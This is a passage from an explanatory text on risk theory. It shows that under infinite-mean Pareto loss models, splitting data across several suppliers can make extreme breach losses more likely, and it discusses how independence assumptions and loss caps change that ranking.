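1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²).

| Limit x ($ million) | Chance of exceeding it, one supplier | Chance of exceeding it, two suppliers |
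|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.03% |

The proof for two equal shares is short. Each loss is at least 1, so the average reaches x whenever either loss reaches 2x − 1. The probability that at least one of them does is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)²,

which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. At x = 10 it is 10.2 per cent. The rest of the 11.5 per cent comes from pairs of medium-sized losses, such as 12 and 13.

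The result for α below 1 follows from the one for α = 1. Raising a Pareto loss with index 1 to the power 1/α gives a Pareto loss with index α. This power is convex, so the average of two transformed losses is at least as large as the transform of their original average, and dividing the data between two suppliers is still worse. For α = 0.74, the chance that the loss exceeds $10 million is 18.2 per cent with one supplier and 23.5 per cent with two.

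Dividing the data between two suppliers halves the damage from each breach but doubles the number of suppliers that can have one. For very high limits, dividing the data equally among n suppliers multiplies the chance of exceeding the limit by about n^(1 − α). With ten suppliers, exceeding the limit is about 1.8 times as likely as with one if α is 0.74, but only 0.58 times as likely if α is 1.24, the value estimated from the French complaints. Dividing the data could therefore make an extreme loss more or less likely, depending on which estimate of α is right.

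Chen and colleagues also prove that the result cannot hold for losses with a finite mean, unless the losses are always equal. When the mean is finite, a single loss and the average of several have the same mean, so first-order dominance cannot rank them. Second-order dominance ranks spreading the risk higher. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) explains that this is the classical case for diversification.

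#### Conditions

In most years a supplier has no breach. The result still holds if each supplier has the same chance of a breach, but the difference can be small. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance in a given year and α = 1, the chance of losing more than $10 million is 1 per cent with one supplier and 1.015 per cent with two. With α = 0.74, the chance is 1.8 per cent with one supplier and 2.2 per cent with two.

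The suppliers need not be equally risky. If one supplier's loss dominates each of the others', using that supplier alone dominates any division of the data among them. Vincent also shows that, under his conditions, choosing one supplier at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, dominates dividing the data, even when no supplier is best in this sense. For a version of the Pareto distribution with whole-number losses and an infinite mean, he shows that one loss dominates an equal division, though it may not dominate some unequal divisions.

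Independence is harder to justify, because suppliers often run the same software. If one flaw always causes the same loss at two suppliers, dividing the data between them makes no difference. The theorem allows negative dependence, in which a small loss at one supplier makes small losses at the others less likely. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) later extend the theorem to mixtures of independence and perfect dependence in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, but report finding no other natural model of positive dependence under which it holds.

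The loss must also be proportional to the share of the data that each supplier holds. Dividing the data is even worse if every supplier needs a copy of the same confidential file, since any breach then exposes it. A second supplier can be well worth having if it keeps the service running when the first fails, because this reduces the loss from a failure by more than the second supplier's share.

### What a cap on losses changes

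One objection to models with no finite average is that every real loss has a limit. A 20-machine network can lose only 20 machines, and a firm can lose only what it owns. The objection holds for the network, because the limit is known and large outbreaks actually reach it. Its mean loss is finite, so all the earlier methods work.

The limit on monetary losses is much less certain. Chen and Wang accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that imposing a limit can give varying or misleading results. The table uses R and T to show how much can depend on the limit, replacing every loss above a cap with the cap itself.

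| Cap | Mean loss, R ($ million) | Mean loss, T ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10.9 | 15.6 | R first-order dominates |
| $1 billion | 24.1 | 26.6 | no ranking |
| $10 billion | 50.5 | 40.5 | T second-order dominates |
| none | infinite | infinite | no ranking |

The lowest cap excludes the crossing at $140 million, so R looks better in every respect. With the highest cap, T has the lower mean and passes the single-crossing test. The order of the means reverses at a cap of about $2.1 billion. An analyst who ranks such losses should therefore report the range of caps for which the ranking holds.

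Sometimes the subject matter suggests a cap. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* puts the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records, at a time when breaches of more than a billion had already occurred. The harm from a failure of widely used software has no comparable countable limit. Exceedance probabilities for losses below a cap do not depend on where the cap is, so an operator who only needs to know how often losses will exceed $10 million can compare R and T without choosing a cap.

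#### A cap on each loss or on the total

The choice between one supplier and two depends on what the cap applies to. If it applies to the firm's total loss, for instance because the firm has limited liability, using one supplier still first-order dominates using two. With α = 1 and assets of $100 million, the firm pays $5.6 million on average with one supplier and $6.3 million with two.

If the cap instead applies to each supplier's loss before the firm's share is taken, the means are finite and equal, and dividing the data second-order dominates using one supplier, however high the cap is. Chen and colleagues show that one supplier is still less likely to exceed any limit up to the smallest share multiplied by its cap. With two equal shares and a cap of $100 million on each loss, this holds for every limit up to $50 million. At $10 million, for example, the chance of exceeding the limit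 is 10 per cent with one supplier and 11.5 per cent with two. The advantage reverses soon above $50 million, and the chance of losing more than $60 million is 1.7 per cent with one supplier and 0.1 per cent with two.

A firm that would already be ruined by a loss of $10 million therefore has reason to use one supplier. Its customers, who bear any losses the firm cannot pay, may be better off if it uses two.
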